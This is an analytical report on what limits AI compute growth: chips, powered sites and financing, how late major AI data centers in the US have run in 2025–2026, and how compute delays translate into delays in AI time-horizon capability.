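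The same reasoning applies to the whole industry. Chips sit in storage until a powered hall is ready if sites are scarce, while a shortage of chips leaves powered halls partly empty. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the first situation, saying that Microsoft risked having chips it could not plug in because it lacked enough finished buildings close to power.

In January 2026 an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, whether electricity would limit demand for AI chips. Wei replied that cloud companies had told him they began arranging power five or six years earlier, and that their bottleneck was now chips: "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He added that TSMC had looked into supplies of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problem (TSMC, 2026).

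A cloud company that wants more chips has a reason to tell its chipmaker that chips are the only thing holding it back. TSMC's investors also like to hear that demand exceeds supply. But Wei had a strong incentive to check whether the demand was real, because TSMC was about to commit more than $50 billion to equipment and factories in 2026, and he admitted to being "very nervous" about it.

The two accounts also concern different dates. Nadella was talking about chips that Microsoft already had or would soon receive. TSMC was planning factories whose chips would reach data centers a year or more later. A company can therefore be short of data halls in 2025 even if the industry expects to be short of chips in 2027.

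By June, Wei was describing shortages almost everywhere. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that he listed power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. The same week, he said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Wei's comments in July are better evidence that chips were scarce. He told investors that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology that could take over some of the work. A company rarely welcomes a competitor's technology unless it can't meet demand itself, although Wei noted that TSMC would also gain by selling more wafers. On the same call, TSMC (2026) raised its capital budget for the year from the $52–56 billion planned in January to $60–64 billion.

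In October TSMC sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data center construction. The company concluded that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power, construction and its customers' finances. News reports differ on what it expects next. The Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) says TSMC predicts tighter supply in 2027. In the Chinese report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei calls the gap large but says he can't tell whether it will widen or narrow.

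Memory may be as scarce as packaging capacity. Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, told investors in December 2025 that it had sold its whole output for 2026. In January Wei expected higher memory prices to keep sales of phones and personal computers nearly flat, which suggests that AI buyers were outbidding other customers. TSMC now counts a memory shortage and late data centers among the risks in its planning, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). An AI chip is useless without its memory, so extra packaging capacity would not help much if memory ran short first.

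### Whether money is the real limit

A developer with enough money can prepay for transformers, outbid others for chips and build its own power plant. A project that seems to be delayed by a shortage of transformers, chips or power could therefore be short of money.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test this. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced a $50 billion US building program. By August 2026 investors had committed nearly that much in loans, without Anthropic having to borrow the money itself.

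A separate company created for the deal borrows about $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's chips, totaling more than a gigawatt. It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The interest rate on that part is 5.75 percent or less. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, and its rate is 8.5 percent.

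The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack will rent them, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, still receive 7.75 percent interest. Epoch AI thinks the rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading developers. The evidence supports this more clearly for 2026 than for later years, because lenders were relying mainly on Broadcom and Google. Only 13 percent of the chip loans depended on Anthropic and the racks alone. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. If Broadcom backed the same amount per gigawatt, its guarantees would total about $600 billion, minus whatever the developers had repaid by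 then.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a total bill of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Its discussion featured executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much smaller than Google or Amazon and borrow on worse terms, so money may well limit them while the largest companies can still pay. The largest companies are also becoming more dependent on lenders. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of five of them to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

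### A test for which limit binds

A limit is binding if relaxing it slightly would put more compute into use. The number of chips running is roughly the smaller of the number available and the number that finished sites can power.

Chip companies sold about 19 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If each needs 1.2 kilowatts of facility power, the figure for Nvidia's GB200, together they need about 23 gigawatts of new sites. If builders finish only 20 gigawatts, about 2.3 million H100-equivalents will sit unused. Another gigawatt of sites would then bring about 830,000 of them into use, but another million chips would add no usable computing power. If builders finish 26 gigawatts, 3 gigawatts of sites will be empty, and only more chips would add computing power.

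Nobody publishes both numbers accurately enough to compare them directly, so a forecaster has to rely on indirect signs. The price of renting a working chip is a poor sign, because it rises when either sites or chips are short.

| Binding limit | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Powered sites | Chips in storage; a growing gap between chip deliveries and use; buyers postponing chip orders |
| Chips | Finished halls waiting for servers; sold-out packaging and memory; developers postponing the fit-out of new halls |
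| Finance | Developers canceling chips and sites together; sharply higher interest rates; lenders refusing debt without a guarantee |

In late 2026, chips are more likely than sites to be the tighter limit on the world's compute, at odds of perhaps two to one. Chip packaging was sold out in the summer, TSMC still could not meet demand in October, and buyers had not visibly cut their orders. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave was putting new hardware to work within weeks. If chips are the tighter limit, the chips meant for a late building mostly go to another site, and the delay reduces the world's compute very little.

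Powered sites are clearly scarce too, which keeps the odds from being higher. Developers would not pay so much extra for on-site power if they had nothing to put in the halls. TSMC's decision to send its own inspectors suggests it takes the risk of unfinished sites seriously. Some chips may also be sitting uncounted in warehouses, which would mean sites are already the tighter limit.

The balance could change within a year or two. TSMC expects to double its output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027, although phones will take many of them. It is also adding three factories for the older 3-nanometer process. A developer that ordered a power transformer in December 2026 and waited the average 128 weeks would receive it in mid-2029.

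## How late AI data centers are

Problems with power, permits and equipment affect a forecast only by changing when a site opens. In 2026, three research firms published different estimates of data center delays, which could all be right because the firms count different projects and define "late" differently. Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 to open after that year. SynMax thought about 40 percent of US projects would be more than three months late, while SemiAnalysis hardly changed its forecast. The record is clearer for the largest AI sites because Epoch AI published a dated forecast for five of them in November 2025. Most of those five have slipped by two to four months.

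### What each percentage counts

Sightline's figures come from a list of 777 projects worldwide, each larger than 50 megawatts and announced since 2024. In February 2026, its analyst Olivia Wang wrote in *Data center outlook* that about 140 of these projects, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open that year. Only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 gigawatts showed no visible progress, although a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

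The forecast for 2026 also relies on the record for 2025, when 26 percent was late, but it is unclear whether that means 26 percent of capacity or of projects. Wang gives it as a share of capacity, Latitude Media as a share of 110 projects, and OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline saying both. A late one-gigawatt campus counts as much as twenty late 50-megawatt sites when measured by capacity, but only as much as one of them when measured by project.

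Sightline seems to count a project as late if it was due in 2025 but slipped into 2026. That rule includes a one-month delay from December to January but misses an eleven-month delay from January to December. Another 10 percent of projects moved their opening dates without much notice, so the rate for 2025 could be 26 percent without them or 36 percent with them.

The choice of projects probably pushes the rate up. The listed projects due in 2025 were all announced after the start of 2024, so their developers had promised to open them within two years. That would exclude most sites that take four years from land purchase to opening, which is not unusual. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers.

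SynMax uses satellite images to predict which data centers will be late. It compares a project's construction progress with the opening date that a company has given investors or that SynMax's partner IIR Energy has on file, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). The Financial Times published the 40 percent figure on April 16, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Most of the projects SynMax flagged in April had not yet missed a deadline.

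By June, SynMax's findings were more mixed. Several projects were ahead of public expectations, but companies had postponed about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity to late 2027. SynMax doubts the new dates because many projects due in late 2027 had not cleared their land about 18 months ahead, whereas half of those originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had done so by June 2024.

The $3 billion in its title is the revenue SynMax expects companies to lose by the end of 2027. SynMax assumes that a megawatt brings a big cloud company $3.5 million of revenue a quarter, so $3 billion is only what about 860 megawatts would earn in three months. The delayed capacity would be larger if much of it belonged to landlords, who earn about a sixth as much per megawatt.

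SemiAnalysis doesn't publish a delay rate. The small changes that Knuhtsen and colleagues report are revisions to a forecast of total capacity, which may already allow for many late sites. A site that opens early can also offset one that opens late.

The firm leaves most speculative projects out of its near-term forecast. It considers a project past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits. Energy Abundance's Data City in Texas is an example of the kind of speculative project it leaves out. The company announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news since the announcement and no sign of construction in satellite images.

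Counting a whole campus when only its first phase is due can inflate a delay figure. The developer of Cloudburst, another Texas project, plans 1.2 gigawatts but promised only 50 megawatts for 2026. Some public estimates list the full 1.2 gigawatts as due that year, which makes the delayed capacity 24 times as large.

| Firm | Projects counted | Meaning of "late" | Figure | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
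| Sightline Climate | Large projects worldwide, announced since 2024 | Misses the year it was due | 26% in 2025; 30–50% expected in 2026 | Utilities, energy companies, infrastructure investors |
| SynMax | US projects | Progress suggests opening more than three months late | About 40% | Investors and suppliers |
| SemiAnalysis | North American projects it considers likely | None; it reports changes to its own forecast | About 1% for cloud companies' own sites, under 5% for rented ones | Technology companies and investors |

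All three firms sell the data behind their figures. Sightline Climate (2026) used its finding to launch a newsletter on the power industry, and its clients include utilities that could lose money by building for data centers that never open. SynMax's customers want to know about a delay before the company building the data center admits it. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset and calls other firms' forecasts "vibe-coded", meaning assembled by an AI tool from press releases. Each firm has publicized the figure that makes its own product look most useful, though that doesn't make any of the figures wrong.

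News reports then turned Sightline's prediction about delays into a claim that half of US data centers were delayed or canceled, although the firm had counted only nine cancellations (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported the same prediction from a firm called Currence. The figures of 777 projects and 5 gigawatts under construction were also the same, so the report repeated February's count and did not independently confirm it.

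An invented example shows how the three firms could all be right. Suppose developers have announced 16 gigawatts of capacity to open in one year. Nine of those gigawatts have land, power and permits, and the other seven have little beyond an announcement. None of the seven opens that year, so 44 percent of announced capacity is late, as Sightline predicted. A firm that never counted those seven wouldn't need to change its forecast. Many of the projects with land, power and permits could also be four months behind, as SynMax warned, and still open before December 31.

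### What had opened by late 2026

The firms disagree about how much was being built. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction at their own sites, which is more than Sightline found worldwide.

Epoch AI's data implies that far more than 5 gigawatts was under construction in February 2026. The dated estimates that Epoch AI had published by September 2026 add up to about 6.4 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2025 and about 13 gigawatts at the start of September. The sites it tracks therefore added nearly 7 gigawatts of IT power, or almost 9 gigawatts of facility power, in eight months. Some of the dates are estimates, but these sites probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

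This shows that Sightline's list of 140 projects is a poor guide to total capacity. It doesn't prove that those projects opened on time, because some of the new capacity is at campuses such as Google's in Omaha and New Albany, which were already running in spring 2024 and may not be on a list of projects announced since then.

Sightline's prediction was also less pessimistic than the headlines suggested. If half of the 16 gigawatts opened on time, that 8 gigawatts would still exceed the record of nearly 6 gigawatts that Axios gives for 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to exceed 2025.

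The final figures for 2026 won't be available until after the year ends, but other recent indicators point to both heavy building and more cancellations. The property company CBRE found record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent of space in the main US markets vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Tenants were taking new space about as fast as builders finished it. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reported that the number of canceled projects doubled to sixteen in the third quarter. Most canceled projects never reached construction, so the increase would reduce openings more in 2028 than in 2026.

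### Dating a site from above

Developers rarely announce the day a building starts operating, so analysts have to infer it. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution satellite images to see when crews clear land and put on roofs. It then buys sharper images to identify the cooling units and count their fans.

A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products uses the number and size of cooling fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

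Epoch AI estimates IT power by dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat. The estimate is less accurate when analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can calculate the power from that number instead, which is more reliable.

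Analysts can estimate a data center's capacity from its cooling equipment, but they need other evidence to tell whether it is operating. Trucks and loose equipment around a building suggest that construction continues, while tidy rows of parked cars suggest that it has finished. Infrared video from a drone is better evidence, because an operating data center gives off heat.

### A forecast for five sites

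Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 4, 2025) forecast when five US sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. All five were well under construction, so the forecast tests how well someone with good satellite images can predict the last few months of a project.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Best estimate | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
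| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Full size in June 2026, probably just under 1 GW | 3 months, to full size |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Between January and July 2027 | 8 to 14 months; about 6 with the original list of buildings |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

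If the forecast had been right, the five sites together would have had at least 5 gigawatts by the end of July 2026. They had about 4.2, and that was with Colossus 2, by then well above one gigawatt, making up for part of the shortfall at the other sites. They passed 5 gigawatts around the start of November, three months late.

Crews began clearing land for Amazon's New Carlisle campus in February 2024. The first seven buildings were running by June 2025. Only those seven of the 30 planned buildings were running in October, when the campus "became fully operational" according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Four more buildings brought the campus to 626 megawatts of IT power in December, or about 750 megawatts of facility power.

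The next five buildings still had unfinished generators in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the buildings started operating on March 23, bringing the site to 910 megawatts of IT power and 1,090 megawatts of facility power. Two more followed in October, about four months later than Epoch AI's usual rule predicts, which is that a building starts operating five months after its roof is finished.

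xAI planned to take **Colossus 2** from land clearing to one gigawatt in 12 months, but it took about 15 and a half. Its IT power grew in large steps, from 239 megawatts in October 2025 to 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June. The dates are fairly reliable because SpaceX described each group of chips in its IPO filing, and Epoch AI found enough cooling equipment and turbines for those power levels.

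The site then caught up on computing capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By the end of November 2026 it had nearly 1.5 million, and Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 1,246 megawatts, ahead of New Carlisle. A site can therefore miss one milestone by four months and still meet a forecast for the year.

**Fayetteville.** Microsoft's site, which Epoch AI also calls Fairwater Atlanta, had two buildings running by October 2025. The last building had a finished roof and all its mechanical equipment in February 2026, but crews were apparently still testing it in mid-May. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that both remaining buildings were operational on June 14. The site's 636 megawatts of IT power corresponds to between 760 and 890 megawatts of facility power, so it probably never reached the forecast gigawatt. Because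 that shortfall comes from an overestimate of the site's size, the three months it took beyond March are a better measure of the construction delay.

Meta built part of its Prometheus campus as weatherproof tents, which went up much faster than the power plants they needed. At the end of August 2026, twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked complete but still had no power. Infrared video of six others showed heat coming from only four. The gas plant next to those six was running 69 percent of its turbine capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating.

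Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the site at 471 megawatts of IT power on that date and estimates 676 megawatts by the end of November, if both gas plants were fully running by then. If facility power is 1.2 times IT power, Epoch AI's multiplier for big cloud companies, the site would reach one gigawatt of facility power in July 2027, or in January 2027 if the multiplier is 1.4.

Some of this apparent delay comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts as Prometheus. In April 2026 it removed five older buildings and a tent after learning that they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed, according to its *Changelog*. It had assigned the older buildings 129,000 H100 chips, which would use nearly 190 megawatts of IT power. With those chips included, the site would have reached one gigawatt around the end of November, six months late.

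Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* uses a broader definition that includes computing capacity Meta rents nearby and connects to the campus. By this definition, there was no delay, and Meta reached one gigawatt well ahead of a conventional schedule. This definition may be the most useful for forecasting the size of Meta's largest training run, as long as the connections are fast enough.

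### Abilene, building by building

The Stargate site in Abilene has eight identical buildings. Each provides 103 megawatts of IT power and needs 147 megawatts of facility power, so six buildings need 882 megawatts and seven need more than one gigawatt. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Buildings | In operation by | Total IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
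| 1 | September 2025 | 103 MW | Satellite images; announcement by Crusoe |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 MW | State construction filing; satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | 412 MW | Satellite images; a statement by Oracle in April |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's call with investors |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The Abilene site fell behind at Buildings 3 and 4. In January 2026, Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI thought it was on track to start within three months. Both buildings looked complete by March 24, although few cars were parked outside. On April 22, Oracle announced that 200 megawatts was operational at the site, enough for only Buildings 1 and 2.

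Epoch AI moved its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4 from April to late May, and for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Oracle later said it had delivered six buildings by September 10, so the site missed the July estimate by at least two months. The full four-month delay is less certain because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

Abilene also suggests why satellite forecasts tend to be too early. Buildings 3 and 4 apparently looked finished about two months before they were ready to use, because satellite images don't show progress on indoor fit-out and commissioning. New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Fayetteville and Abilene all slipped by two to four months, even though the forecasts were made two to eight months ahead. If builders had been working at half the expected speed throughout, the longer-range forecasts should have missed by much more. The similar delays are better explained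 by forecasters underestimating how long the final stage takes, although four sites are too few to be confident.

### How precise these slips are

Epoch AI's usual margin of error for IT power, a factor of 1.4 at 80 percent confidence, is large for a test that depends on crossing one gigawatt. New Carlisle would have passed one gigawatt in December 2025, a month early, if its true power were 1.4 times the estimates, and would not have passed it yet if its true power were lower by the same factor. Amazon's buildings there have no large cooling units outside, so analysts can't check the estimates with their cooling model.

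The delay at Abilene can be estimated more precisely. Six sources put the facility power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts. At 190 megawatts, six buildings would be enough, and the site would have reached one gigawatt by September 10. At 139 megawatts, it would need all eight, which moves the date only to November.

Epoch AI had only three to six high-resolution images of each site, so it often estimated opening dates by assuming that a building progressed as fast as earlier ones. New Carlisle's March date and Abilene's November date are both such estimates, and each could easily be wrong by a month or two.

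Confusing IT power with facility power causes larger errors. New Carlisle reached one gigawatt of IT power in October 2026, so comparing that date with the forecast would give a delay of nine months instead of two. Abilene would never reach one gigawatt by that measure, because all eight buildings together have 824 megawatts of IT power.

### Sites due from 2027 onward

The first stage of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin opened roughly on time, but the second is behind schedule. Microsoft planned to open the campus in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*, and Epoch AI had forecast March for the first phase. Microsoft announced that it was operational on April 16. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts and forecasts a second building in February 2027.

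Epoch AI now expects the full campus to be running in May 2028, eight months later than the September 2027 date it gave in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of facility power from four buildings. Microsoft has since redesigned the later phase as nine buildings, and Epoch AI now expects 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts from the full campus. Crews were still grading the land in May 2026. The redesign delays the compute, but it isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, since it may suit newer chips better.

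The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, was one of SynMax's main examples of a late project. Tom's Hardware lists a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts and a delivery date in the second half of 2026. In early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with a building under construction on only one of them. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.

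Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the first building. According to state filings, builders will finish Building 1 in February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and testing, which would make the building ready in August 2027. Epoch AI expects the tenth and last building in November 2028. The site is almost two years late if all of it was due by the end of 2026, but construction is about two months late if that date was only for handing over the first building.

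No plausible schedule would have 1.4 gigawatts running at the site in 2026, though the denials from OpenAI and Oracle could be true of a schedule they have not published. A forecaster who expected the whole site to be running that year should move most of its capacity to 2028.

### Typical slips

A leading AI site whose buildings are already going up typically runs three or four months late. The first phase in Wisconsin was about one month late, New Carlisle two, Fayetteville three, and Colossus 2 and Abilene four. Prometheus was the exception, slipping at least six months because its power plants were not ready. All these delays are measured against forecasts made less than a year ahead. Wisconsin's later phases suggest that dates two or more years away are less reliable, because a redesign or a missing permit can still change them.

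Newer developers have done worse. Core Scientific promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had only about 70 ready by then and passed 250 around the start of July 2026, six months late. Nebius's New Jersey campus had a target of 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but was still at 50 megawatts of IT power in July 2026.

If an announced project has not started clearing land and has no power supply or permits, its advertised date is a very poor guide to when it will open. Some of these projects will open years late, and many will never open. Oracle's Project Jupiter shows that even a well-financed site can be delayed by a year or more if its power source lacks approval.

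Forecasting compute requires knowing how long delays last, which can't be determined from the share of projects that are late. If 40 percent of capacity opens six months late and the rest opens on time, the average delay is 2.4 months. If every site opens three months late, the average is three months, even though the delay rate is 100 percent. Capacity that never opens should be removed from the forecast rather than counted in the average delay.

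## Turning a compute delay into a capability delay

A three-month delay in compute could delay AI capability by more or less than three months, depending on how strongly capability responds to compute and whether compute growth recovers. A model from late 2025 can be used to convert a compute delay into a capability delay. An essay from the same autumn argues that compute growth will slow in any case, because bigger projects take longer to build.

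### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizon grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. So did the compute that OpenAI, the company with the best data, used for research and development. The model treats the growth in compute as the cause of the growth in time horizon, using these symbols:

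| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon at 50 percent reliability, in minutes |
| C | Compute used for training |
| E | Compute used for experiments |
| A | Algorithmic multiplier, which converts training compute into effective compute |
| t | Calendar time, in years |
| F | The function that turns effective compute into a time horizon |
| γ | The percentage rise in Y from 1 percent more training compute, with algorithms unchanged |
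| λ | How strongly extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress |
| β | How quickly further improvements become harder to find |

Capability depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The model assumes nothing about F except that it is smooth. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns this into a statement about growth rates. If g(X) stands for the growth rate of any quantity X, then

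g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)].

These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold yearly growth is twofold growth (two years of doubling multiply compute by four).

Better algorithms come from experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Economists use an equation of this form to model how research produces ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g(A) ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments raise that rate, and past progress lowers it because researchers have already found the easier improvements. When compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at the speed that keeps the fraction constant. If algorithms improved any faster, the bottom of the fraction would outgrow the top and progress would slow again. The two balance when β × g(A) = λ × g(E), so

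g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to this speed takes only months, and they ignore it. They also assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as their total, and the equations combine into

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(C + E).

Because time horizon and compute both grew at constant exponential rates, the ratio between those rates was also constant. If that ratio stays the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, time horizon growth would fall from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

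The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the factor about 0.89. In the long run, doubling research and development compute would therefore multiply the time horizon by about 1.85. Nearly half of that effect comes through experiments, so a forecaster who considers only training runs would miss that share of a lasting slowdown's effect.

The model leaves out researchers and treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

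### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. The lines for different model families should also have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They mostly inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

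The test produced 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in training compute. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, leaving the largest with too little for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training result. This raised the R² to 0.949.

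These results are fairly good evidence that more training compute lengthens time horizons in a regular way, though they come from only two families. They don't test the other half of the model, which is whether and how strongly experiments drive algorithmic progress, because algorithms are the same within each family.

The historical trends don't settle that either. Any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year. A sharp change in compute growth would be much more informative, but the data up to 2025 contain none.

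The model gives a plausible figure for algorithmic progress. Subtracting the contribution of training compute from the growth in time horizon implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a different method, estimates four- to fivefold. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the 95 percent confidence interval around 3.5 runs from about 2 to 37.

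### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time-horizon growth by multiplying the expected growth rate of compute by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. They estimated OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

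On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50 percent reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50 percent reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 percent reliability | About 7 years |

Harder milestones slip more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. A milestone reached in early 2028 is hardly late, but each doubling needed after that takes longer than it would have on the old trend and adds to the delay. Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay just as requiring longer tasks does. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is four to six times shorter at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so reaching a one-month horizon at 80 percent takes another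 2.0 to 2.6 doublings.

The published delays also show how severe the assumed slowdown is. Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about two doublings and adds two years of delay, or one year per doubling, so a doubling that took seven months on the old trend takes about 19. Going from 50 to 80 percent reliability adds three years of delay over 2.0 to 2.6 doublings, which implies 21 to 25 months per doubling. In the model, these doubling times correspond to compute growth of roughly 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, down from about fourfold. The delays are rounded to whole years, so these figures are approximate, but the seven-year delay clearly depends on a very large and lasting slowdown.

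The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative, and newer plans show little slowing before 2028. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had tripled its data center power in each of 2024 and 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI expected its power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, power will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. With the same gain in chip efficiency, computing capacity would grow about 3.3-fold a year. According to the model, that would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to only about eight months.

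The delays could also be longer than the main forecast suggests. The Llama and Qwen results fit slightly better if each increase in compute helps a little less than the last (the R² rises to 0.972). Under that assumption, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Such a large change from a small improvement in fit shows that forecasts of a slowdown depend heavily on how the largest models behave, for which there is the least data.

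### A slip and a slowdown compared

Suppose AI's time horizon must double five more times to reach some milestone. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was about that far from one-month tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as 4.9 hours, based on METR's data, and a working month is 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, the milestone is 35 months away.

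If all of a developer's compute slips by four months, the milestone moves by four months at most.

Now suppose instead that compute growth falls from threefold to twofold a year and stays there. If time-horizon growth falls in proportion, the doubling time becomes

7 × ln 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 11.1 months.

Five doublings then take about 55 months instead of 35, a delay of about 20 months.

| Doublings still needed | Time on the old trend | Cost of a four-month slip | Cost of a fall from threefold to twofold growth |
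|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | Up to 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 14 months | Up to 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 35 months | Up to 4 months | 20 months |
| 8 | 56 months | Up to 4 months | 33 months |

For a milestone one doubling away, a slip and a slowdown cause about the same delay. For more distant milestones, a forecaster who mistakes a slowdown for a slip will underestimate the delay several times over. Kwa and colleagues make a similar comparison using OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If that horizon had been half as long, AI would reach one-month tasks about 0.6 years later. If the doubling time became twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

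A temporary slowdown in compute growth leaves a fixed delay. If compute doubles in a year instead of tripling, it ends the year a third below the level it would have reached. If it then goes back to tripling each year, it stays about 4.4 months behind its old path, and later milestones are late by about the same amount. The typical slips of three or four months at leading sites therefore delay milestones about as much as one year of slower growth does, provided that the slips affect all of a developer's compute and don't get longer.

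### Whether bigger projects slow themselves down

The worked example assumes a slowdown but doesn't explain it. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho offer an explanation in their Epoch AI essay, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They argue that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors are more likely to fund a smaller increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Each wait gets longer as projects grow.

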